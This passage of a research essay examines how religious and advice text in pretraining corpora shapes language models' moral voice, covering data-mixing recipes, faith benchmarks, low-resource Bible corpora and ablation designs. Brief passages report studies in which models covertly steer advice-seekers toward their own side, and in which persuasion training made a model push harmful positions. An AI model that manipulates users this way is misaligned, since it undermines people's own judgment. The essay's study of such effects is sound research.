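error on task *i* = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the *m* categories. The fit gives cᵢ and the A values, and a lower A value means that adding text from that category reduces the error more. The method then finds the shares that minimise the average error over 52 tasks. A penalty discourages mixtures far from the natural proportions, and a cap limits how often the model can train on the same text.

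Half of the 52 tasks test mathematics or code. The others include Social IQa and the humanities part of MMLU, which has questions on world religions and moral disputes. These questions have set answers, so they test knowledge of what people believe. None of the tasks tests what a model says about right and wrong unprompted.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to a collection of web pages, academic PDFs, code and mathematics in which religious text made up 4.8%. Computing the mixture from scratch reduced that share to 1.9%, while reusing ratios from earlier mixtures to save computation reduced it to 0.6%. Yet the two approaches improved average benchmark performance over the natural proportions by 12.2% and 12.0%, respectively.

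So models trained on mixtures with a threefold difference in religious text can get almost identical benchmark scores. This doesn't prove that religious text has no effect on the benchmarks, because the mixtures also differ in many other categories. But choosing a mixture by these scores only loosely determines how much religious text it contains. If the difference changed a model's moral voice, a developer relying on these scores could not detect it.

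For their search, Chen and colleagues trained small models on random topic mixtures, setting any topic below 5% to zero. Religion averaged about 5.6%, so many of those models must have trained on no pages labelled Religion. This created an accidental experiment in leaving those pages out, but with only 30 million parameters each, the models are probably too small to reveal much about moral voice.

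### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmix and used it to choose the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole recipe in *Olmo 3* and have released the data, so readers can follow what happens to religious text at each step.

The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion with cleaning rules and deduplication. One rule deletes stock phrases such as "items in cart", which removes some sales text before any classifier runs. Another step finds repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 90 words) and deletes most of the copies, keeping at least one. A psalm quoted in full on hundreds of parish websites would presumably lose most of its copies, while the preachers' own words around it would stay.

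Next, the team sorted the pages by topic but not by format, so the mixing step cannot treat a sermon differently from a catechism. Their classifier was faster but less accurate than the one in the original scheme. Judged against labels from larger models, it misses 22% of religious pages, and 17% of the pages it labels Religion belong to other topics. For Social Life, the figures are 35% and 39%.

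The team also scored every page with a quality filter much like DCLM-fastText. Its reference set includes WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best up to seven times. About a third of the web documents entered the final mix.

This step may matter more for voice than the topic shares do. It drops the religious pages that least resemble a chatbot conversation and may include several copies of those that most resemble one. On average, the recipe draws 0.55 tokens for every token in the web pool. In a topic used at that rate, the top 5% of pages could supply 0.05 × 7 / 0.55, or about 64%, of the text if each were repeated seven times, the maximum. The share for Religion could well be lower, because pages may be repeated fewer times.

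The mixture gives much more weight to science and software. The final pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code. The two Olmix mixtures with 1.9% and 0.6% religious text were experiments, but they allow a rough estimate of the final mix's religious content. Religion made up 3.5% and 1.8% of their web text. If Olmo 3's web text falls in that range, religious web pages make up 1.4% to 2.6% of the pretraining mix, or about 80 to 160 billion tokens.

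The true share could be higher. Olmo 3 needed about six times as many tokens as those experiments assumed, and Chen and colleagues found that mixtures stay closer to the natural proportions when more tokens are needed. The mix and the topic classifier are both public, so anyone could replace this estimate with a count. Even at the low estimate, the mix contains eight times as much religious text as the 200-billion-token corpus, so a small share of a corpus this size is still a lot of religious writing.

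After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues added a stage called midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. Mathematics makes up 19% of it, code 20% and question answering 14%, and other models generated most of that material. The team tested candidate datasets for benchmark gains in short training runs. General web pages supply 22.5% of the midtraining text. If 3.5% of that web text is religious, religious web pages make up about 0.8% of this stage.

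Some of the synthetic text began as human conversation. For one dataset, the team used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to turn discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. This process can preserve facts from a discussion but presumably removes the manner of the person who explained them.

Another 6% of the midtraining text consists of instructions paired with answers, including conversations of the kind developers normally save for post-training. Olmo 3's base model has therefore trained on assistant replies. If it answers a question about a family loan in an even, counselling tone, that tone could come from those replies as easily as from advice columns or sermons.

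## What current models say about morality and religion when not asked

Much religious text remains after filtering and mixing, but the assistants trained on it seldom mention religion unless the user does. When Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models their 150 everyday questions, only 8.4% of the answers referred to religion, or about 13 per model.

Researchers measure a model's default voice by asking it open questions, giving it value questionnaires, asking it to judge everyday dilemmas, and categorizing the vocabulary and arguments in its answers. Each method can miss something that another detects. For example, a model that endorses prayer on a questionnaire may never recommend it to a user.

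### Open questions about everyday life

The 150 questions belong to AllFaith, a benchmark that the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI released in May 2026. The consortium's members work at Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Typical questions are "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

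Most of the questions came from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that Olmo 3's quality filter also used. The team extracted about 1.2 million candidate questions from 838,000 conversations, and two language models cut these to about 1,100. Their instructions were to discard any question that used religious words, and to keep the rest only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The team then picked 205 by hand and added 138 from faith communities and partner universities. Of these 343, they kept the 150 on which models and the public differed most.

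To find out what the public expects, the team surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each read ten questions and rated whether an answer would refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"). Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the assistants' answers from 0 to 4, and the team converted these scores to yes or no.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that, depending on the topic, Americans expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers, while models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. Deseret News (2026) reports that models mentioned it in below 5% of answers to existential questions.

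| Topic | Americans expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The average survey rating was about 3, or "Maybe", so "expected" is a strong word for what many respondents meant.

These figures fit badly with one of the study's main claims, that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. In the table, grief has the highest rate and existential questions the lowest. Wingate and colleagues put grief among the high-scoring topics in one passage and among the low-scoring topics in another. The two passages use different category names, so one may describe all 343 questions and the other the final 150. If models did mention religion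 when asked about death, those questions would have shown little mismatch, and the final selection would have removed them. *JaleesBench* (2026), a later test of AI spiritual counsel, repeats the claim about abstract questions, but the results need to be recounted before anyone relies on that claim.

The judge's scores also need checking. One user had made many mistakes in the past year and wanted to know what to do. GPT-5.4 ended its answer by suggesting a therapist, a counselor, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. The judge is supposed to give a point for a passing mention in a list, yet Wingate and colleagues print this answer as an example of a zero. They leave further tests of the judge to future work. They also asked each model each question only once. The same model may answer differently in an app that adds its own instructions.

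Most models scored near 10%. Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *AIs don't like religion* that the highest scorer, xAI's Grok 4.20, stayed below 30%. On a stricter count of "meaningful references", the rate across models was 2%. The 27 models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Wingate later told Sinai and Synapses, which produces a podcast on religion and AI, that the team had not yet rerun the test on newer models.

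### Whether public expectation is a fair standard

Vigliarolo objects that a model could reasonably omit faith-based answers when people don't ask about faith. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) adds that the survey recorded what people expect to hear, which may differ from the best answer, and that all the respondents were American.

One of the benchmark's examples illustrates the objection. For "How old is the universe?", the public's expectation that an answer would mention religion was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly higher than for the question about past mistakes (0.63). The models answered about 13.8 billion years, which the benchmark counts as omitting religion.

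The survey's wording may also have raised expectations that religion would come up, because it introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might arise between "two ordinary people". Someone may well expect a neighbor to mention prayer but not want a chatbot to.

The benchmark can compare one model with another, but it can't measure how often models mention religion across all the personal questions that people ask. Its selection steps favored questions that call for religion and then, among those, the questions on which models fell furthest short. The choice of question writers is also open to criticism, but it matters less. Of the 150 questions, 109 came from real users and 41 from partners in faith traditions, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials. The team had asked these partners for topics on which religion offers valuable insight.

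Wingate and colleagues reply that every answer leaves something out, so a test for omissions needs an outside standard, and that public expectation is a better one than their own ideal. Even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings. The researchers suggest that a model could list clergy or prayer among several options, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. They do not want religion in every answer. In the Sinai and Synapses interview, Wingate argued that secular rationalism is a principled stance, not a neutral one, and that sending a grieving user to a congregation could relieve the isolation that chatbots may worsen.

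This answers the charge of proselytizing fairly well, though it doesn't show that expectation measures quality. A comparison across all 343 questions supports the researchers' case better, because the final selection could not have distorted it. The correlation between public expectation and model behavior was only 0.26, so expectation accounts for about 7% of the variation in what models do. The public's average ratings hardly varied from question to question, which limits any correlation and may partly explain the low figure.

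### Steering between faiths

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a second AllFaith study, tests what models say once religion has come up. In each prompt, a user says they have belonged to one religion all their life, feel drawn to another and want the model's thoughts. The study used 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models answered each prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's score was within a point of their consensus 88% of the time.

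For each religion, the team calculated:

directional preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

A model that flatters every user would score high on both and get a preference of zero, so ordinary flattery can't produce a nonzero preference. All 20 models had a positive preference for Catholicism and a negative one for Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, they also favored the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavored atheism and agnosticism, but models disagreed sharply on some faiths. According to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026), Grok and Anthropic's models leaned against the Bahá'í faith. The average for Buddhism is balanced only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two others strongly disfavored it.

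Atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses both rank near the bottom, but for different reasons. Models discouraged people from joining Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave. They supported both becoming an atheist and leaving atheism, but supported leaving more strongly. So although these assistants sound secular, mostly because they rarely mention religion, they do not on average promote atheism.

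Whether these preferences amount to bias is disputed. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses about shunning and pressure to conform. Israelsen and colleagues accept that models may be responding to real differences in what religions demand of members. Wingate answers that one could list grievances against any religion, so a model should be equally cautious about all of them or equally supportive. The pattern itself seems fairly robust, since each affiliation stayed in roughly the same place when the team reworded the prompt for three models and four affiliations.

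### What questionnaires find

Earlier, researchers gave models questionnaires used to study people. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues used a 16-question Pew Research Center test that sorts Americans into seven religious types. They tested mostly small models, of around 7 billion parameters, and expected them to be secular because they assumed web text was mostly free of religious values. Six models came out as highly religious, five as somewhat religious and three as non-religious. Only one fell into the most secular type.

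Liu and colleagues conclude that the training corpora must contain a good deal of religious content. That is true of web corpora, but the questionnaire is weak evidence for it because some of its items, such as "How often do you attend religious services?", make no sense for a program.

A second test in the same study reveals a worse problem. A model rates its agreement with 133 statements, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the test scores it from 0 to 100 on ten axes, with 50 as neutral. A model that agrees with every statement, regardless of content, will have scores a little away from 50, because an axis rarely has equal numbers of statements for and against. A model that disagrees with every statement will score equally far from 50 in the opposite direction, so the two models' scores on each axis will add up to 100.

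The scores of two models, LongChat and Vicuna, add up to exactly 100 on eight of the ten axes. On the axis from religious to atheistic, for example, they scored 45.97 and 54.03. The most likely explanation is that each model gave nearly the same response to every question. Yet the Pew test had classed LongChat as somewhat religious and Vicuna as non-religious. At least some of the variety that Liu and colleagues found may therefore come from the models' answering habits.

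Other models in the study were clearly not neutral. Qwen 1.5 scored 34 on the same axis, toward the religious end, while GPT-4 Turbo, the only commercial model, scored 53. These results are still a reason to doubt that models are uniformly secular. But they describe small models from 2024 or earlier, and the answers a model selects on a form may have little to do with the advice it gives about a marriage.

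### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Models can be tested on real-life dilemmas instead of questions that don't apply to them, such as how often they go to church. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged who was at fault. Another model then rewrote the posts without changing the conflicts.

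Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same post again (4% to 13%). Retelling the story without the forum's own language, in a plainer first-person voice or in the third person, changed 24.3%. The format of the task mattered more. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three formats, which were verdict first, explanation first, and no instructions.

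Free-form answers are the closest to what users see, but they are also the hardest to score. Two people who sorted 100 of them into five verdicts agreed on 66%, and on 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator. Any single figure for how often a model blames people therefore depends heavily on how it was measured.

The effect of retelling may be linked to pretraining. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one may contain the same moral facts but resemble very different training text. If a model's answer draws on several genres, and the prompt determines how much each one contributes, removing the forum's phrases should reduce the influence of forum replies and could change the verdict. A more ordinary explanation is that a neutral narrator may make a story sound more reliable than someone defending their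 own conduct would.

### Moralizing and persuasive tone

Verdicts are a poor measure of tone, so researchers code the wording of answers. Word lists have the same limits for moralizing as for religious language. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers newspaper letters, parliamentary debates and other genres in four languages, used a word list to find candidate passages. Annotators then had to decide from the context whether each one moralized, because an ordinarily neutral word such as "guise" can express moral blame in an accusation.

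A model's moral voice can also show in its grammar. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tracks a model through reward training on moral dilemmas. Early answers justified their claims with "because", while later ones derived obligations with "must", in shorter and more categorical sentences. The later answers sounded more like a sermon, but a search for religious words would have missed the change.

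*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) turned 40 Reddit posts asking for information or advice into simulated conversations with five models. A model annotator checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. All but three of the 7,657 model replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

The near-100% figure partly reflects a broad list of techniques, which includes logical appeals and encouragement. It is hard to give useful advice without either, and longer replies have more room for techniques. The mix of techniques is more informative. Models used logical appeals in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% for people. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. People relied more on negative emotion and the testimony of non-experts. They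 also sometimes used threats, time pressure and appeals to what others approve of, which were rare or absent in the models' replies.

Personal testimony, warnings and communal norms are also familiar parts of preaching. By this measure, the models' default voice is closer to a consultant's than a preacher's, or to a counselor's when the subject is distress. The individual rates deserve some caution because two expert annotators agreed well on common techniques but less well on rare ones. Their kappa was 0.85 with all labels weighted equally and 0.60 with all techniques weighted equally.

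A model can favor one side of a question while sounding balanced. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made a model choose a side on a question and then sent it two requests for advice, one from a user leaning toward that side and one from a user leaning against it. In the paper's examples of users who had to act on the advice, both replies favored the model's side, sometimes openly and sometimes not.

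Training text can produce this kind of persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that after further training on persuasive text about harmless topics, a model became more likely to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones. But like the persona experiments, this experiment used concentrated text, so advertisements scattered through pretraining data may not have the same effect.

### The puzzle

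Most assistants sound secular, although about 5% of the web text that developers start from is religious. They give procedural and therapeutic advice and leave religion out, and a six-language study found that they rarely reason from divine command. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

The prompts may lead models to draw on secular text, because the AllFaith filter removed every question with religious wording. Suppose that 100 web pages answer questions about saving a marriage, and ten of them give religious advice. If five of those ten open with a question that uses a religious word, and none of the other ninety do, removing such questions leaves 95 pages, of which five are religious. A model that faithfully reproduced the remaining pages would mention religion about 5% of the time, even though nothing had suppressed it. A low rate can therefore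 be consistent with the corpus. The wording of the prompt clearly matters. *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), which tested 46 models for an evangelical organization, found that ethics scores changed significantly when the prompt added "according to Christianity".

The religious text in pretraining data may be mostly descriptive, especially after filtering for educational value, and a model trained on it could describe religion well without speaking as a believer. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites a Catholic case study in which models reduced distinct theological claims to general perspectives. Surveys of world religions do much the same, so the models might have learned this from descriptive text, but it might also come from developers training them to avoid taking sides.

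Post-training may have replaced or muted a religious voice. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models, so any such effect is probably a by-product of rewarding cautious, therapeutic advice. Israelsen and colleagues also point to post-training, because differences between models, including in how they treat particular religions, account for 36% of the variation in the conversion scores, and they think pretraining alone is unlikely to produce this. But developers also filter and mix their corpora differently, which weakens the inference. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model is a more direct test.

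Finally, the gap may partly reflect how it was measured. An answer about forgiveness can draw entirely on Christian teaching and still score zero on AllFaith. The benchmark also compares models' answers with what people expect, whereas a pretraining corpus contains what people wrote. Poungpeth and colleagues compared models with real Reddit comments on the same posts, and researchers could do the same for the 150 AllFaith questions. If about 8% of human replies on the web mention religion, the models are reproducing that rate. If the figure is closer to 50%, some step in preparing the data or training the assistant has removed most of those mentions.

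## Languages in which scripture is much of the available text

About 5% of English web text is religious, but in hundreds of smaller languages, most of the text in a web corpus comes from Bible sites. Missionaries translated the Bible to win converts, and engineers later collected the translations because they could find little other text. Nobody chose this share to shape a model's voice, so these languages offer a natural experiment in how a very high share of religious text affects it.

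*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a public corpus of 5 billion web documents in languages other than English. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, so Northern Uzbek counts twice, once in Cyrillic and once in Latin letters. In 1,320 of the pairs (about 70%), more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and Bible sites account for most of this.

To get this figure, the team looked for websites that recur across many small languages, labeled 39 of them by hand as Bible-related, and counted their documents. This method overcounts by including everything on jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, whose articles cover many subjects, and undercounts by missing text such as a sermon on a small congregation's own page.

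The software that sorts pages by language probably adds to the imbalance. For many languages, its only clean training text came from the Bible. It may therefore recognize a chapter of Mark but miss a forum post in the same language, which would make the Bible's share of the corpus higher than its share of what speakers have put online.

### Why the Bible and not other scriptures

Protestant missions were committed to local languages, and missionaries sometimes had to create a writing system first. Tangkhul, spoken by 150,000 to 200,000 people, mostly in northeast India, first appeared in writing in 1897, when the missionary William Pettigrew compiled a primer. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) found no earlier translation system or public parallel text for the language, and built their own corpus mainly from the Tangkhul Bible.

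In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) lists practical reasons to use the Bible as language data: it exists in more than 2,000 languages, is translated with great care, is often free to use, and has numbered verses that line up across languages. *PrOnto* (2023), a set of tests for language models, uses 1,051 New Testament translations in 859 languages from the repository ebible.org. Even these translations vary in tone. In one version of a passage, Jesus asks "how can I prove this to you?", while a more formal version of the same verses has no such question.

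The other major source, JW300, contains 1.48 billion tokens of text from jw.org in more than 300 languages. Most of it comes from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. A magazine article that applies a religious outlook to an everyday subject resembles a sermon or an advice column more than a chapter of Leviticus does, so JW300 is arguably a better test than scripture of whether those genres shape a model's voice.

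No other religion has an obvious counterpart to the Bible's presence in web text across many languages. Hutchinson cites an audit of another web corpus, MADLAD-400, which found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages and reported no significant amounts of Quran text in any. One reason is that Muslims have traditionally been cautious about translating the Quran.

Arabic and Hebrew both have plenty of text other than scripture. FineWeb2 contains 32.8 billion words of Standard Arabic and 8.5 billion of Hebrew. The Quran has roughly 77,000 words, so it would take more than 4,000 copies to reach 1% of the Arabic, and deduplication removes most copies. Commentaries, rulings and sermons could still be a substantial share, but Penedo and colleagues report only the size of each corpus, not its religious content.

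### What narrow models produce

*Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (Azunre, Osei and colleagues, 2021) presents the first contextual embedding models for Twi, the most widely spoken Ghanaian language. The researchers took a model trained on more than 100 other languages and trained it further on the Twi part of JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts. When the resulting model filled in the blank in "This presented a difficult problem for ___", its five most probable answers were "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan".

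*Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as showing that a model trained on JW300 "frequently" produces biblical names. "Frequently" is a strong word for two printed examples, one of which, a sentence about the effect of a situation on "my father", drew no biblical names in its top five predictions. The names are also better evidence of the model's vocabulary than of its stance, since predicting that Satan has a problem is not a judgment of anyone's conduct.

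In 2018, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and translating it from Maori to English produced a warning that events showed the world "increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced phrases about cubits and the sons of Gershon that resemble verses in Exodus and Numbers. Some users blamed ghosts, and the story spread quickly, including in Kelleher's *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (2018).

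Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that developers train such a translation system to produce fluent language whatever the input, so when the input is unlike its training examples, it writes a fluent sentence unconnected to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, so Google might have relied on the Bible for training. Google declined to say whether it had.

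Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, largely confirmed this account in January 2019, in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*. He explained that when the system is given gibberish, it outputs something common in the target-language half of its paired examples, and that for some languages the first such examples Google found were Bible translations. If they had been legal documents, the output would have been legalese. The Maori prophecy also mentions the Doomsday Clock and sounds more like a modern tract than the Bible, so the training text may have included preaching as well as scripture.

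The mixture formula from the first section predicts this behavior. A string of "ag" is about equally unlikely in every genre, so the output depends only on each genre's share of the training text.

Translation models trained on scripture produce much less religious text when the input is meaningful. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a translator from Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, trained on biblical text and a dictionary. Evaluators checked 300 of its translations of dictionary sentences and found possible biblical contamination in 14, or 4.7%. "He killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus", and a door in a rock cliff became a stone coming out of a tomb. The 4.7% may be an overcount, because the words treated as signs of contamination include "bagel", which is not a biblical word.

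Automatic scores can miss such errors. The sentence about Jesus scored 61 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping letter sequences, because most of its letters match the correct translation.

Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages*, report that some translators trained on the Bible in 39 Brazilian languages returned memorized training sentences instead of translating. Rephrasing the training sentences reduced the problem, which suggests that repeated exact wording matters as well as the amount of religious text.

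Bible verses make up as much as 81% of the Tangkhul translator's 38,336 sentence pairs, yet the conversational mistakes that Vashai and Maiti print are not religious. "Today I will drink more water" came out as a plan to drink a little milk, and "Stop hanging out at night" became "No night exploration again?" They chose these examples from a sample of 100 translations, so religious errors may exist elsewhere. The main weakness they describe is that the system was trained on too little everyday speech to translate it well.

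Speech recognition constrains the output even more tightly, because the system has to match a recording. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports that recognizers trained on New Testament readings show "only little bias" in their language compared with recognizers trained on other material. Hutchinson objects that the researchers give few details and compare their data only with a dataset based on English Wikipedia. Even a finding of no bias would reveal little about what a model writes when it has no recording to match.

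### Whether this carries over to large assistants

Training data with an extreme share of religious text can clearly make a narrow model output religious words, especially when the input contains little information. This is only weak evidence that such text shapes the moral voice of a large assistant.

Training text that is about 5% religious may affect a model quite differently from text that is about 80% religious. Many translation systems search for the most probable output instead of drawing at random, which exaggerates majorities. Hughes gave the example of an occupation that is male in 60% to 70% of the training text, which a translator might present as male every time. Similarly, a system that always responded to nonsense in its most common genre would produce only religious text if 80% of its training text were religious, and none if 5% were. A system that draws at random would produce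 religious text 80% and 5% of the time in those two cases. Findings from languages where most of the text is religious therefore cannot simply be scaled down to English.

Languages with a high share of scripture usually have very little text of any kind. A third of the language-script pairs in FineWeb2 have 100 documents or fewer. A model trained on little text memorizes more of it, so the effect of religious text is hard to separate from the effect of scarcity. Some small languages have corpora dominated by Wikipedia instead of the Bible, and comparing models trained on Bible-heavy and Wikipedia-heavy corpora of similar size would help separate the two effects.

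These languages are also a tiny part of a large multilingual model's training text. FineWeb2, which excludes English, has 1,665 language-script pairs with fewer than 10,000 documents each. Based on the size bands that Penedo and colleagues report, these pairs hold at most about 3.5 million documents in total, or 0.07% of the corpus. A model trained on such a corpus plus English could learn Twi grammar and vocabulary partly from religious text but take its advice from English text. For example, if a user asked in Twi about lending money to a brother, the model might recommend setting boundaries, as English advice often does, but use words it learned from *Watchtower*.

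The Twi experiment suggests that broad earlier training does not always outweigh later religious text. Azunre and colleagues started from a multilingual model, and biblical names still appeared after they trained it further on JW300 alone. But that last stage was entirely religious, while a large assistant typically trains on many languages together and then goes through post-training.

Researchers do not appear to have measured the religious voice of large assistants in these languages. Hutchinson describes a 2023 project that extended language models to 500 languages and tested them partly on retrieving Bible verses, which measures skill rather than voice. The six-language study of moral reasoning covers only major languages. A direct test would put AllFaith's 150 everyday questions to one assistant in Twi, Tangkhul and several languages whose available text comes largely from Wikipedia,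 with native speakers as judges. It would also need people's answers to the same questions, because speakers in a devout community may mention God more often than Americans do, regardless of what the corpus contains.

### Whether to use sacred texts as data

Part of the case for using scripture is that some languages might otherwise have no model at all. Azunre and colleagues called their Twi models the best they could do with the text available, and planned to reduce the bias by training further on 25,421 new sentence pairs. Hutchinson acknowledges that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* reports that Christian ethicists consulted for the project said most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning.

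That consultation leaves out the people whose religions the translations were meant to replace. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) describes an internal conflict in Zoquipan, in the Mexican state of Nayarit, that began when Christians used a newly translated Bible there. The paper's first author belongs to the community. Hutchinson also discusses the human rights scholar Makau Mutua, who calls the encounter between missionary faiths and Indigenous cultures cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks the term fits some cases but may be too strong where communities have blended the new religion with their own, as the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia did.

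Hutchinson objects that researchers treat scripture as just data. Thousands of papers in the field's main archive appear to use religious texts, and nearly half of the 88 Bible papers he examined concerned Indigenous languages, but discussion of the ethics was rare. He distinguishes between judging a project by its consequences and judging it by how the researchers obtained the text. Consequences include offensive mistranslations and what a missionary organization does with any money researchers pay for its translations. Questions about sourcing include whether the community consented and the translators were paid fairly.

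He asks researchers to consult the communities involved and to state their own religious position. These modest requests would not settle a case in which church members welcome a translation system trained on the Bible and their neighbors object. He does not call for a ban, and he does not weigh the benefits.

Copyright has already restricted the use of some religious text. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, trained translation models on JW300 until it received legal advice in 2023 that this breached copyright. It asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, but they refused. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech collection, uses only scripture recordings whose licenses allow reuse.

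Other teams now avoid scripture. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excludes Bible text to avoid religious bias, and reports that the people whose works it used instead had consented. The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia (FPCC, 2026) advises Indigenous communities not to rush into AI partnerships and to decide what they want from the technology before adopting it.

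## Experiments that change the training text

Comparisons between languages don't separate the effect of religious text from the effect of having little text. Training models that differ only in the text of interest, then comparing their answers, can separate them. Researchers have done this with partisan news, animal-welfare passages and stories about AI, and others have trained models entirely on old books. No published experiment appears to have removed religious or advice text and then measured the model's moral voice, so the evidence comes from these related experiments.

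### Defining the effect of a genre

Take some voice score, such as the percentage of everyday questions that a model answers with a mention of religion. The causal effect of a genre on that score is:

effect = average score after training on the full corpus − average score after training on the same corpus with the genre replaced by an equal number of other tokens

If models trained on the full corpus mention religion in 8% of answers, and models trained without sermons do so in 5%, the sermons raise the rate by 3 percentage points.

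If an experiment removes sermons from the training text without replacing them, the model also gets less training. It may then write worse in general, and that alone could change its tone. The choice of replacement also affects what the experiment compares. Suppose sermons make up 5% of the corpus and advice columns 1%. If random pages fill the gap, the share of advice columns barely grows. If more advice columns fill it, their share rises to 6%, and the experiment compares sermons with advice. Filling the gap with encyclopedia entries about religion keeps the topic roughly constant, so any difference must come mostly from the genre.

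Model size matters because a small model may write too poorly for anyone to judge its moral tone, and because an effect in a small model can shrink in a larger one.

Two models trained on identical text will give somewhat different answers if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values and the order of its training text. Suppose their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect a true effect of 1 point. With eight runs per corpus, the standard error of the difference falls to √(2/8), or 0.5 points, and an effect of 1 point becomes just detectable.

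### Ways to change the text

Removal with replacement is the experiment in the definition. It means pretraining at least two models from scratch, so it is expensive.

Training a model on only one genre, such as sermons, shows what a model can learn from that genre. It doesn't show what the genre contributes to a mixture, where the model may learn the same things from other text, or where other text may outweigh the genre's influence.

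In continued pretraining, the experimenter trains an existing base model further on the text of interest. This takes little compute, but the new text comes last and in concentrated form, which probably exaggerates its influence.

Late insertion mixes the text of interest into only the final part of pretraining, as developers do with material they choose for midtraining.

Early experiments of these kinds did not measure moral voice. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues posted *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. According to a summary by Myntti and colleagues, Longpre's team pretrained small models on data filtered by age, domain and toxicity. Removing a domain such as books is close to removing a genre, but the team measured the models' skills and toxic output.

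The same year, Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested the question more directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then scored the models' responses to a political questionnaire. The scores generally moved toward the politics of the added text. This is good evidence that training text can shift a model's measured political stance, but not that it changes what the model writes when nobody asks about politics.

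### Models trained on one register

In the largest comparison of genres, Myntti and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, giving most of the models text from a single register. They tested the models on nine benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and information | 46.5% |
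| Full corpus | 45.7% |
| Description (a subregister) | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational Description | 43.7% |
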